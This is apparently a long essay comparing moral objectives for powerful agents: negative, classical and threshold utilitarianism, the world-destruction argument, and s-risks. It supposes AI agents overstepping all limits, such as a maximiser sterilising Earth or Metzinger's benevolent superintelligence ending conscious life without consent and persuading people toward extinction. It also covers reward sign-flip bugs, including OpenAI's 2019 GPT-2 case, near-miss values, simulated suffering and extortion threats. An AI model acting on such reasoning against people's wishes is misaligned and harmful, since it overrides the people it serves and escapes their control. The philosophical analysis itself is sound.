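The "Better Futures" essays compare possible futures with the best that humanity could achieve. *No Easy Eutopia* gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, and "mostly great" if it is worth more than that.

A universe of hedonium would be close to the best possible if only pleasure mattered. If autonomy, knowledge or friendship also matters, it might be worth almost nothing. But filling the universe with rich and varied human lives would waste most of its resources if conscious pleasure were the only good.

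Much also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as the net total, twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would capture about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people, with very little suffering. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guarantee of this utopia.

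Another model multiplies several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If five factors take random values, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. Hedonium would score almost perfectly for happiness but close to zero for autonomy and diversity, so its product would be tiny. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a model leaves out futures worse than extinction. This is a serious gap for anyone concerned with negative states, because a universe of torture would score about the same as an empty one.

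A future can score low without being bleak. Fin Moorhouse's *Better Futures discussion thread* warns against picturing a future worth 0.00001 as barren, since our own world without its pain might score no higher. People can also hit a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but flight is common because people aimed for it.

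Some moral views put a ceiling on value. Whether this makes a great future easier to reach depends partly on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference, because humanity probably contributes so little of the total that the view is almost linear in that contribution. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads. A separate view caps goods and bads individually and then subtracts the bads from the goods, while a joint view subtracts first and caps the result.

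The table applies the formula x / (x + 1) to worlds made of good and bad star systems. There are 10²² systems available, and one good system is worth 0.5. A bad system is as bad as a good one is good.

| World | Linear, as a share of the best | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 10⁻²² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 9 × 10⁻²² | 0.41 | 0.90 |
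| All good except 1 | almost 1 | just under 0.50 | almost 1 |
| A trillion bad, a trillion and one good | 10⁻²² | almost 0 | 0.50 |

The joint view is the only one of the three that is easily satisfied, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible. In the last row, a trillion systems of suffering and a trillion of happiness cancel out, leaving a world no better than extinction. Adding one more system of happiness brings that world halfway to the best one.

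MacAskill and Moorhouse find the separate view more natural, but it is very sensitive to suffering. One bad system in 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. An agent with this objective would give up half of its good systems to get rid of the last bad one, since that would raise the score by 0.5 and the lost happiness would lower it by only about 10⁻²². Yet if a million systems were already bad, another million would barely lower the score. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that any low limit on badness is implausible. Without a limit, each bad system might subtract 0.5, however many there were, and two of them would outweigh all the happiness that the rest of the universe could hold.

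## Would an objective that puts suffering first do better?

An agent with the net-total objective would replace everyone with hedonium, because enough happiness can outweigh any loss, including everyone's death. Objectives that put suffering first limit what happiness can outweigh, or don't let it outweigh anything. Critics object that an agent with such an objective would also kill everyone, and leave nothing in their place.

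### Four ways to put suffering first

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguished four versions of negative utilitarianism in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. The strict version (minimise N), the lexical version (minimise N, with P as a tie-break) and the weighted version (maximise P − kN) are among the six objectives defined earlier. In the threshold version, which falls between the lexical and weighted ones, no amount of happiness makes up for suffering above a certain severity, but enough happiness can outweigh milder suffering.

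Suppose an agent can create a world with 99 units of extreme pleasure and 1 unit of extreme pain, or create nothing. If pleasure and pain have equal weight, the world scores 99 − 1 = +98 and the agent creates it. If suffering has a weight of 100, the world scores 99 − 100 = −1 and the agent doesn't create it. Two more units of pleasure would raise the weighted score to +1, and the agent would create the world. Under a lexical rule, the world is unacceptable however much pleasure it contains.

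The table shows which worlds each agent would create if the only alternative were to create nothing. The pinprick counts as 0.001 units of pain.

| Objective | 99 pleasure, no pain | 99 pleasure, a pinprick | 99 pleasure, 1 extreme pain | A million pleasure, 1 extreme pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net total | create | create | create | create |
| Weighted (k = 100) | create | create | refuse | create |
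| Threshold | create | create | refuse | refuse |
| Lexical | create | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Strict | indifferent | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Many people who give priority to suffering are not utilitarians. Knutsson and Vinding defend a wider family of views that includes theories combining a duty to reduce suffering with rights to life and autonomy, and others that give suffering priority only in politics. The philosopher Ohlsson proposed an absolute ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this means someone else dies or suffers unbearably. The net-total agent would break that ban as soon as it started making hedonium.

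Knutsson and Vinding's case for the priority of suffering rests partly on urgency. People call starvation an emergency, but they don't use the word for a contented person who could be having more fun. Someone whose agony goes unrelieved also has a complaint, whereas if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

### Popper's suggestion and Smart's objection

Karl Popper put forward the best-known modern version of an objective that puts suffering first in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all one person's pleasure another's pain. He wanted people to demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

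R. N. Smart replied in 1958, naming the view negative utilitarianism and pointing out that it would make destroying the world right. If someone could kill everyone painlessly, no one would ever suffer again, and no other act could bring N lower. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem three years earlier, against his own theory. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes this as the most common argument against negative utilitarianism.

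According to Ord, Popper accepted that the conclusion follows if minimising suffering is the test of a right act, but said he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Magnus Vinding disputes this reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*. He notes that Popper called the three rules the most important principles of humanitarian ethics, and saw resisting tyranny as a way to protect the other two. On either reading, Popper had more than one principle, while an agent that only minimises N has no second principle to stop it from killing everyone.

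### The replacement argument

Many philosophers who use Smart's objection prefer classical utilitarianism, which has the net total as its objective. Knutsson argues that the objection gives them no reason for this preference:

1. Negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone painlessly would be right if it led to the least suffering.
2. Classical utilitarianism implies that killing everyone and replacing them would be right if the new beings had a higher total of well-being, even a slightly higher one.
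3. The second implication is at least as objectionable as the first, and any excuse that works for classical utilitarianism works as well for negative utilitarianism.
4. So the killing of everyone is not a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism.

The second premise is hard to deny. If a billion people live without suffering at a level of 100 each, an agent that replaces them with a billion beings at 101 raises the total by a billion. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many of his colleagues had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this replacement argument. Knutsson complains that academic authors have barely mentioned the argument since, though they continue to cite Smart's objection.

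The third premise is more doubtful. The table compares the two theories when the only choice is between killing everyone painlessly and leaving them alone.

| Situation | Classical | Strict negative |
|---|---|---|
| A paradise without suffering, no replacements | forbids killing | permits it |
| A paradise with one pinprick to come, no replacements | forbids killing | requires it |
| A paradise without suffering, slightly happier replacements | requires killing | permits it |
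| Replacements with more suffering and far more happiness | requires killing | forbids it |

The two theories are equally bad at protecting people from being killed, because neither counts a killing as bad in itself. But in the first two rows, the killing replaces a paradise with an empty world. Someone who objects to that loss as well as to the killing still has a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson deliberately sets this objection aside. He is responding to the portrayal of negative utilitarians as violent fanatics, and he treats the claim that their theory gives too little weight to happiness as a separate matter.

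He also thinks that killing to create happiness is worse than killing to prevent suffering. People accept the killing of a badly injured animal, or of a gunman who is about to shoot a crowd, because both prevent harm. Few would kill anyone to make room for someone happier. But euthanasia benefits the animal, and the gunman is the source of the threat. Neither is true of the inhabitants of a paradise who would be killed to prevent one person's pinprick.

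Knutsson adds that the real world is no paradise, so its loss would matter less than people assume. He cites two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, and chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. The experts therefore disagreed about whether billions of chickens' lives are good or bad. Defenders of replacement can point to appealing futures too, such as the night sky imagined by the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, in which every twinkling light is "a blissful robot", though Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual succession in mind.

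### Would killing everyone ever be the best option?

Utilitarians often answer gruesome examples by saying that the gruesome act would never be best in practice. Negative utilitarians have several such reasons not to destroy humanity. Without people, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which starve or die young. If every animal died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Humanity might also one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, though people who settle other planets might spread it instead.

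Killing everyone would also be difficult. Knutsson doubts that nuclear war would do it and sees great obstacles to doing it with an engineered disease. He thinks artificial intelligence is one of the most feasible causes of extinction, but such an AI would probably spread through space and create many new beings that might suffer. A negative utilitarian therefore has reason not to release one. A classical utilitarian might see the same outcome as replacing humanity with something better, although it would be a huge gamble. Knutsson concludes that neither theory is clearly more likely to recommend killing everyone in practice.

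Most of these considerations depend on the person contemplating the act having limited power. An agent that could sterilise the planet, keep it sterile and look for suffering in other galaxies would not need humanity's help. If it were also certain of its objective and had no rivals to bargain with, it would have few practical reasons to spare anyone.

Some utilitarians answer that a good person should follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating, because people who calculate tend to do harm. Knutsson points out that this doesn't change which act is right. If killing everyone leads to the best result, it is still right under either theory, even if a well-brought-up person could never do it.

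### Can happiness count for nothing?

Ord objects to the strict version by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering. It is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants with muzak and potatoes. An agent that minimises N has no reason to prevent this, and Ord thinks anyone would have to be "crazy" to be indifferent. To object to the lexical version, he adds a rose thorn that will prick one inhabitant's thumb. The lexical agent would reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent that prick. In a similar example from Thomas Hurka, the agent would create nothing rather than create billions of ecstatic people and one brief toothache.

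Vinding answers that words like "threat" and "loss" make people imagine disappointment, a form of suffering that the example rules out. He prefers to start with no world and let the agent create either blissful people or people who are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. He doesn't find it obvious that creating the untroubled people would be a mistake. This reply removes a bias towards whatever already exists, but it doesn't help much with an agent that acts in a world where people already have happy lives, since there the choice is about taking something away.

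A more radical reply is Schopenhauer's view that no state is better than neutral. If that is right, the strict agent ignores no happiness, because there is none. Knutsson says he can't detect anything above neutral in his own experience. At the high points of his life he has mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next. He allows that other people may choose to label their experiences differently, and isn't sure what more anyone can say.

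Ord also claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson replied with a list of academics who held it or a similar view. One of them, Clark Wolf, defends a middle position. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Wolf thinks pleasure is good in itself but is not the opposite of pain, so it can't cancel pain out.

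### Bliss, torture and pinpricks

Johan Gustafsson accepts that many objections to negative utilitarianism apply equally to classical utilitarianism, so they can't decide between the two. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, therefore looks for a counterexample that affects only the negative theory. The same people exist in both outcomes:

- A: everyone has a century of pure bliss, followed by a pinprick.
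- B: one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

Suppose a century of torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks. If there are more than a billion people, A contains more pain than B, so the strict agent chooses the torture. Yet A seems better for every person in it, including the one who would otherwise be tortured. A also has less inequality.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Vinding answers that the problem is adding up pinpricks. If the bliss is removed from A, a classical utilitarian who adds up pinpricks also chooses the torture. A threshold agent chooses A with or without the bliss, because it ranks torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

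Vinding then offers counterexamples to classical utilitarianism. The first is a choice between two outcomes. Either everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain, or one person is tortured for a century while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. With the same billion-to-one figure, the net-total agent chooses the torture once there are more than about 333 million people, because each of the others gains two tiny pleasures and avoids one tiny pain, a gain of three units.

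Gustafsson replies that if the tiny pleasures match the pains in intensity, most people would want the second life, and that those who disagree are imagining pleasures that are too faint. Vinding thinks this reply assumes what Gustafsson needs to prove and ignores the person being tortured.

In Vinding's second case, the agent can choose a neutral century for everyone or a world in which one person is tortured for the whole century. Everyone else in that world is tortured for 50 years, then gets 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure. Their torture and intense pleasure cancel out, leaving only the tiny pleasures. Once there are slightly more than a billion people, these add up to outweigh the one person's century of torture, so the net-total agent chooses this world.

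This case is closer to Gustafsson's, because almost everyone might reject what the theory recommends for them. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people, in which about 45% said they would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The sample is small, and more than half either would accept the trade or were unsure. But half a century of torture is much worse than a minute of intense suffering, so the parallel seems fair. Both theories can make people's lives worse, by those people's own judgment, when a very small quantity is multiplied by a very large population.

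### Putting a weight on suffering

A weighted objective avoids the rose thorn problem, since a utopia outweighs a pinprick at any reasonable weight k. Ord doubts that the weight means anything. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, and if we measure each by how much it contributes to a person's well-being, a unit of one is worth a unit of the other by definition.

Giving suffering a weight above 1 leads the agent to overrule people's own choices. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a race. If suffering has weight k, the exchange scores 10 − 5k, so the agent prevents it when k is above 2, although everyone would gain from it.

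Vinding proposes felt intensity as the common scale. On this view, a pain harms someone more than an equally intense pleasure benefits them, so the extra weight is already part of their well-being and the agent doesn't override their well-being by applying it. This answers the charge of incoherence if people can compare the intensity of a pleasure with that of a pain. It also brings the weighted view very close to the classical one, because an agent that counts each unit of felt pain ten times, on the grounds that pain harms people ten times as much, is maximising total well-being with equal weights.

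Vinding also argues that the objection applies to classical utilitarianism. Some people would refuse intense suffering even for a larger amount of intense pleasure, and classical utilitarianism would in theory oblige them to accept it. An agent that uses a fixed weight can't satisfy both these people and the runners, so it will overrule somebody unless it lets each person decide.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

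The main objection to letting happiness outweigh suffering is that it leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The original Repugnant Conclusion is that a population of very happy people is worse than a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, this remains true even if the larger population also includes any number of people being tortured, no matter how many very happy people the other population has.

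An agent that maximises the net total prefers a world with a thousand tortured people and no very happy ones to a world of ten very happy people. The ten people, at 100 each, have a total of 1,000. The thousand, at −100 each, have a total of −100,000, but adding 101,001 people at 1 each brings the total to 1,001.

Putting a weight k on suffering doesn't prevent this exchange. If k is 100, the thousand tortured people count for −10 million, and the agent needs 10,001,001 people at 1 to reach the same score. A lexical agent never accepts the exchange, and neither does a threshold agent if the torture is above the threshold.

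Vinding says that a convincing case for classical utilitarianism must deal with examples like this. A classical utilitarian could answer that people can't imagine such large numbers, and that each of the barely good lives counts for something. But the strict agent has a similar problem, because it would rather have ten billion people in agony than a large enough number of people whose lives are only slightly bad. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

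Stories about torture may also provoke the wrong intuition. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city owes its happiness to the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Some citizens leave when they find out. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the citizens are using the child. In *The weight of suffering* (2022), he changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, but rescuing the child would still destroy the city. In this version, he no longer judges that the child's suffering outweighs everything good about Omelas. Ord suggests a similar explanation for people's dislike of utopias built on forced suffering. Vinding replies that most people accept causing some suffering to prevent more, but not to create pleasure, which a rule against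 using people wouldn't explain.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen also shows that people who reject the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion may have to accept that some suffering is beyond compensation. With numbers added, the argument goes like this:

1. Ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. One tortured life is therefore worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Otherwise one tortured life would be no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad lives. Two would then be no worse than 2,000, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first step.
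3. However many happy lives an agent adds to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives with them makes the world worse.
4. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding one tortured life also makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it.

The argument relies on three assumptions. Any two populations must be comparable, "at least as good as" must be transitive, and people whom a choice doesn't affect must not alter the ranking. Mogensen considers giving up each one, but he can't take seriously giving up transitivity. Without the third, a decision to have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

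Denying that all populations are comparable is more plausible but helps little. It leaves open whether one tortured life can be compensated for, but still implies that ten billion cannot. One estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so there would be ten billion tortured lives if just one in 10¹⁸ of those people had one.

Total utilitarians reject the first step by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and Mogensen thinks his argument may be a reason to judge them less harshly. Someone could instead say that the tortured population and the slightly bad one are incomparable. But then, if the future held enough tortured lives, the immediate end of all sentient life would not be worse than survival, a conclusion most people would also dislike.

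Objections to the third step are the least familiar. A person can reject it by giving each life two scores, the first for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and the second for trivial pleasures and pains. The second totals are compared only when the first totals are equal. One deeply good life at (1, 0) and a million slightly bad lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0) because its first total is higher. A tortured life might score (−1, 0), and two deeply good lives would outweigh it.

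This choice could decide whether the present world is good on balance. There are about 10,000 trillion ants, and trout and cod lay thousands or millions of eggs for every fish that survives. If these short lives are slightly worse than nothing and the third step is true, together they could easily outweigh all human happiness. If the third step is false, the best human lives might outweigh any number of these short ones.

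### Where would the threshold be?

A threshold has to fall somewhere on the scale of pain. Ord imagines a chain of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If there are 100 steps and each step up makes the pain at most twice as bad, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as bad as a pinprick. If happiness can outweigh a pinprick, a vast amount of it should then outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds seems to need a step where the pain becomes infinitely worse.

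Vinding replies that the argument assumes badness is an ordinary number which can be added and multiplied. A defender can say agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without claiming that it is infinitely many times as bad.

In Gustafsson's example, an agent can give everyone a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. Or it can give everyone a century of pain just below that level. The threshold agent chooses the century of pain, however large the population is.

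Vinding offers two answers that a defender could give. The first is to put the line between mild discomfort and real pain, so that the second outcome is only a century of discomfort. That makes the choice easier to accept, but it gives up the idea that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation. The second is that the line is vague, as with baldness. People can live with vague lines, but an agent that ranks every outcome has to place each pain above or below the line. If its designer leaves some pains undecided, the agent can't rank some outcomes.

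The question came up again in a 2025 debate among utilitarians. One proposal avoids a sudden jump by making the happiness needed to offset a pain grow without limit as the pain approaches the threshold at which no amount is enough. For example, if the threshold is an intensity of 10, a pain of intensity s might take s/(10 − s) units of happiness to offset. A pain of 5 would then take 1 unit, a pain of 9.9 would take 99, and a pain of 9.999 would take 9,999. On this view, utilitarians who accept that some pains would take astronomical amounts of happiness to offset are close to agreeing that some can't be offset at all.

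The case for a threshold in that debate relies on a thought experiment. People imagine living everyone's life in turn, with perfect knowledge of how each would feel, and decide whether any amount of happiness afterwards would make them accept 70 years of the worst possible torture. Only someone who would refuse has a reason to think that no amount of happiness justifies the torture, and it is hard to know how a perfectly informed person would choose.

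The formula also does not solve Gustafsson's problem. Suppose someone must endure 70 years of suffering above the threshold. An agent can shorten this by one hour, but only if a trillion people who would have been happy instead live in pain just below the threshold. A threshold agent would make this trade, because it puts suffering above the threshold first. At least one defender of the view became less confident in it because of this example.

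### Small probabilities

Threshold objectives also have a problem with risk. If no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering, it seems that no amount makes up for an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of it either. A person choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would have to work out which was less likely to lead to a cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known.

Almost every action slightly changes the probability of extreme suffering, so an agent that puts suffering first and takes all these changes into account would behave much like one that minimises extreme suffering and gives happiness no weight. Its designer could have it ignore probabilities below a certain size, but then it might accept a long series of tiny risks that add up to a large one.

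The same reasoning brings back Smart's objection. Some future person will almost certainly have a life bad enough to cross any ordinary threshold, so on this view it seems better if nobody is born. Mogensen calls this the view's greatest drawback and suggests two ways to soften it. First, the threshold might be so extreme that nobody is likely to reach it, though the view's sensitivity to tiny probabilities makes this less reassuring. Second, a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do, so a person might agree that extinction would be better and still have strong reasons not to bring it about. A maximiser has no such reasons, because it does whatever leads to the outcome it ranks highest.

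### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a thought experiment about an agent that reaches this conclusion on people's behalf. The agent is a superintelligence that knows far more than people do, reasons better about ethics and wants what is best for them. It has no hidden goal, and its designers made no mistake.

The superintelligence concludes from its knowledge of minds that suffering matters more than joy and that conscious life on Earth contains more suffering than people admit. It understands that people miss this because evolution gave animals a powerful drive to go on existing, which distorts their judgement of their own lives. Metzinger calls this drive existence bias. The superintelligence also knows that no one can suffer from not existing, so it decides that it would be best for all future conscious beings on the planet never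 to exist, and acts out of compassion to bring this about.

Metzinger's scenario is useful for separating two worries about powerful agents, though he did not offer it as a prediction. Most disaster stories involve an agent that wants the wrong thing or measures it badly, but the agent in this scenario does what its values require.

A critic of the conclusion can dispute how much people suffer, or whether suffering takes priority over joy. The step from "no one suffers from not existing" to a decision about people who already exist may also be a mistake. Not having been born harms nobody, but preventing people from having children or from going on living thwarts plans they have now. Knutsson and Vinding make the related point that death may harm people by violating their wish to live, even if nothing positive in their future makes up for their suffering. If the superintelligence counted such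 wishes, existence bias would be a source of preferences that deserve respect as well as an error to correct.

### Häyry's alternative

*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) builds a negative theory around this idea. The theory recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. Happiness still has no value in itself, and wanting a new phone every other year is not a basic need.

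Under the theory, if something that causes suffering or loss of autonomy frustrates a person's basic need, others have a provisional duty to help when the person doesn't accept it and can't deal with it themselves. If the person does accept it, nobody else has a duty to act. The provisional duty stands unless helping would frustrate someone else's basic needs. The theory doesn't settle that case, which is left to a wider ethical inquiry based on logic, common sense and proportion.

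Häyry tests this with an imagined Big Red Button that would make humankind vanish instantly. A negative utilitarian who counts only suffering would have a duty to press it. On Häyry's theory, humankind can accept the suffering that continued existence brings, so nobody has a duty to end it. The theory allows those who disagree to end their own lives but not other people's. If everyone agreed to let the species die out, doing so would be rational but not a duty. Häyry extends a similar protection to animals, because their behaviour suggests an instinctive will to survive.

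In the worked budget, with ten people at −3, an agent that only minimises N was indifferent between curing, numbing and killing them. Häyry's theory also protects autonomy, so an agent that followed it could not kill or numb people who objected. It would also have no reason to save resources for new happy minds, so it would cure all ten for 50 units if they wanted the cure and nobody else needed the resources to avoid suffering. No maximiser in the earlier table of objectives reliably did this.

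The theory is less helpful when needs conflict. If there were only enough resources to cure five people, it would not determine which five to cure. It also doesn't settle whether people should have children, because parents want to choose for themselves and children have no say in whether they are born to suffer. Häyry thinks there is a strong provisional duty not to have children, a conclusion that most people would reject. But he leaves the final decision open, so the theory doesn't entitle anyone to stop people from becoming parents.

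It is also unclear how humankind accepts its own suffering. Billions of people never vote on the matter, and those in the worst pain may be the least able to object. Häyry assumes that acceptance by the group is enough to rule out the button, which protects the majority from a fanatic but may leave a tortured minority without help. The theory handles individuals better, because it gives someone who can't end their own suffering a claim on others, as long as meeting that claim doesn't deprive anyone else of a basic need.

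Häyry's rule would stop Metzinger's superintelligence from acting without permission but would still let it argue for extinction. Häyry borrows John Stuart Mill's principle that one may reason with people and entreat them, but not compel them, and he claims the same freedom to recommend extinction. Between people of similar ability, this gives each side a fair chance to persuade the other. A superintelligence that understood existence bias well enough might be able to talk people out of it, and Häyry's theory would then count their agreement as autonomous unless it included a test for manipulation.

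## What if the definition or the sign of the objective is wrong?

An agent that minimises suffering needs a good description of suffering, and a designer's mistake can make it use that description to cause suffering. Suppose an agent runs a hospital's pain service, where it prescribes drugs, orders nerve blocks and controls the morphine pumps. Its objective is −N, where N is the patients' total pain. If a programmer drops the minus sign, the agent maximises N, using its information about where each patient hurts and which drug cancels the morphine. The same bug would do far less harm in an agent whose objective didn't refer to suffering, such as one that ran the hospital's car park.

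### A reward with the wrong sign

OpenAI had a bug of this kind in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to maximise

R = r − βD,

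where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the text has drifted from what the original GPT-2 would write, and β is the weight of that penalty. The penalty keeps the text natural.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore maximised −r − βD, writing fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The team had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop the production line, so that any rater could halt the training.

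The incident is in the past and involved a model that wrote only 24 tokens (about a sentence) at a time, but it shows why a reversed objective can be worse than a random one. The output was so bad because the ratings contained accurate information about what people disliked.

A single label can also have the wrong sign, when a rater marks the worse of two answers as better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method that estimates how likely this is for each example, using features such as answer length, since long answers are harder to judge. This helps with scattered errors. But if every label is reversed, the labels all agree with one another, so no one can detect the mistake from the labels alone.

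On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares what different objectives would lead to if their signs were reversed. The net-total objective and strict negative utilitarianism would both lead to a universe full of suffering, because that is the worst outcome under each. The positive-only objective is safer, which Tomasik jokes may be the only good argument for it. An agent that minimises P has a reason to prevent pleasure but none to cause pain.

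The danger also depends on how much worse things could get. Suppose the hospital's patients would suffer 300 units of pain a day without the agent, and an agent with a reversed sign could raise this to 30,000. Even if the agent otherwise removes all pain, installing it reduces expected pain only if the chance of a reversed sign is below 1%. Tomasik makes a similar calculation for the whole future. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the possible suffering, giving a powerful agent the goal of preventing suffering does more harm than good once the chance of a reversed sign exceeds one in a million.

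He calls this calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. Designers can make a reversed sign less likely by using error-correcting memory and having independent teams specify the objective. Hospital staff would notice the screaming and switch the agent off, so the calculation applies mainly to agents that nobody can stop.

### Objectives that are almost right

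Tomasik uses "near miss" for an attempt to give an agent human values that gets them almost right. In one of his examples, people ask an agent to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each would probably suffer far less than the victims of an agent with a reversed sign, because this agent isn't trying to make them suffer, but there would be an enormous number of them. Strict negative utilitarianism is the safest objective here because it gives the agent no reason to fill the universe with minds. The positive-only objective, which was safest with a reversed sign, would lead to this near miss.

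The agent running the pain service could also create minds that suffer. To find the right dose for one patient, it might simulate that patient a thousand times, and 900 of the simulated patients might get a dose that leaves them in pain. If the simulations are detailed enough to feel pain, and N counts only the hospital's human patients, the agent's score improves even though 900 minds suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

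An agent that learns its values from people can learn bad ones. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) mentions that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. A pain service that learned from medical opinion of that time might withhold anaesthetics for the same reason.

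The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give an agent human values and zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly, so it peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should stop trying, because an agent that cares only about paperclips would be willing to simulate people in agony if the results were useful, while an agent with almost human values might at least avoid the worst tortures.

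### Threats against an agent that cares

Suppose a criminal takes control of the morphine pumps and threatens to stop them unless the agent pays a ransom. The money would otherwise produce 10 units of happiness. Stopping the pumps would cause 20 units of pain, and the agent thinks there is a 25% chance the criminal would do it. If suffering has weight k, the expected loss from refusing is 0.25 × 20k = 5k, so the agent pays when k is above 2. A net-total agent therefore refuses, while a lexical agent would give up any amount of happiness to prevent the pain.

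The more weight an agent gives to suffering, the more a rival can extract by threatening to cause it. An agent could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but this would remove the reason to threaten it only if rivals believed the policy. If a criminal doesn't believe it, the patients may lose their morphine. Sotala and Gloor describe the same problem on a larger scale, in which one superintelligence creates huge numbers of suffering minds to coerce another that cares about them.

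### Risks of astronomical suffering

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has seen in its history. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those were in agony, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

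Such an outcome can be an s-risk even if most minds are happy. Sotala and Gloor distinguish it from a world in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point, and from one in which they do so across the whole of history. A classical utilitarian might accept an s-risk, or a period when miserable lives are the majority, for the sake of more happiness elsewhere or later, but not a miserable majority across all of history.

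They mainly argue that a superintelligence could either cause astronomical suffering or prevent it. If no single power is in control, competition could lead to suffering that hardly anyone wants, for example if anxious or unhappy minds turn out to be the most productive workers. Better technology would also give sadists more victims, perhaps in games full of sentient characters. A superintelligence with good values and no serious rivals could stop all this.

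An agent with bad values might build workers that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour, or run simulations like those in the hospital. A net-total agent might also create suffering, to save time. One estimate is that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, so the agent might launch probes whose control programs suffer instead of taking the time to design better ones.

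Sotala and Gloor discuss the argument that people are usually "not evil, just lazy", so cruelty will disappear once kinder methods become more efficient, as meat grown from cells might replace factory farming. They accept that this could happen but see no guarantee of it. They also claim that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction. Their case for severity is stronger than for probability, because they describe many ways astronomical suffering could come about but don't estimate how likely any of them is.

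Recent work treats these risks as part of AI safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes s-risks as a special kind of existential risk. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) emphasises uncontrolled AI with flawed values and recommends that developers assess how their systems affect suffering. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against treating existential risk as the only priority, since people can affect the long-term future in other ways. Sotala and Gloor worry that discussions of existential risk have concentrated on extinction and neglected futures worse than extinction.

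### Seven safeguards for the pain service

The table shows how seven proposed safeguards would affect the pain service's three failures: the reversed sign, the simulated patients and the threat to the pumps.

| Safeguard | Reversed sign | Simulated patients | Threat to the pumps |
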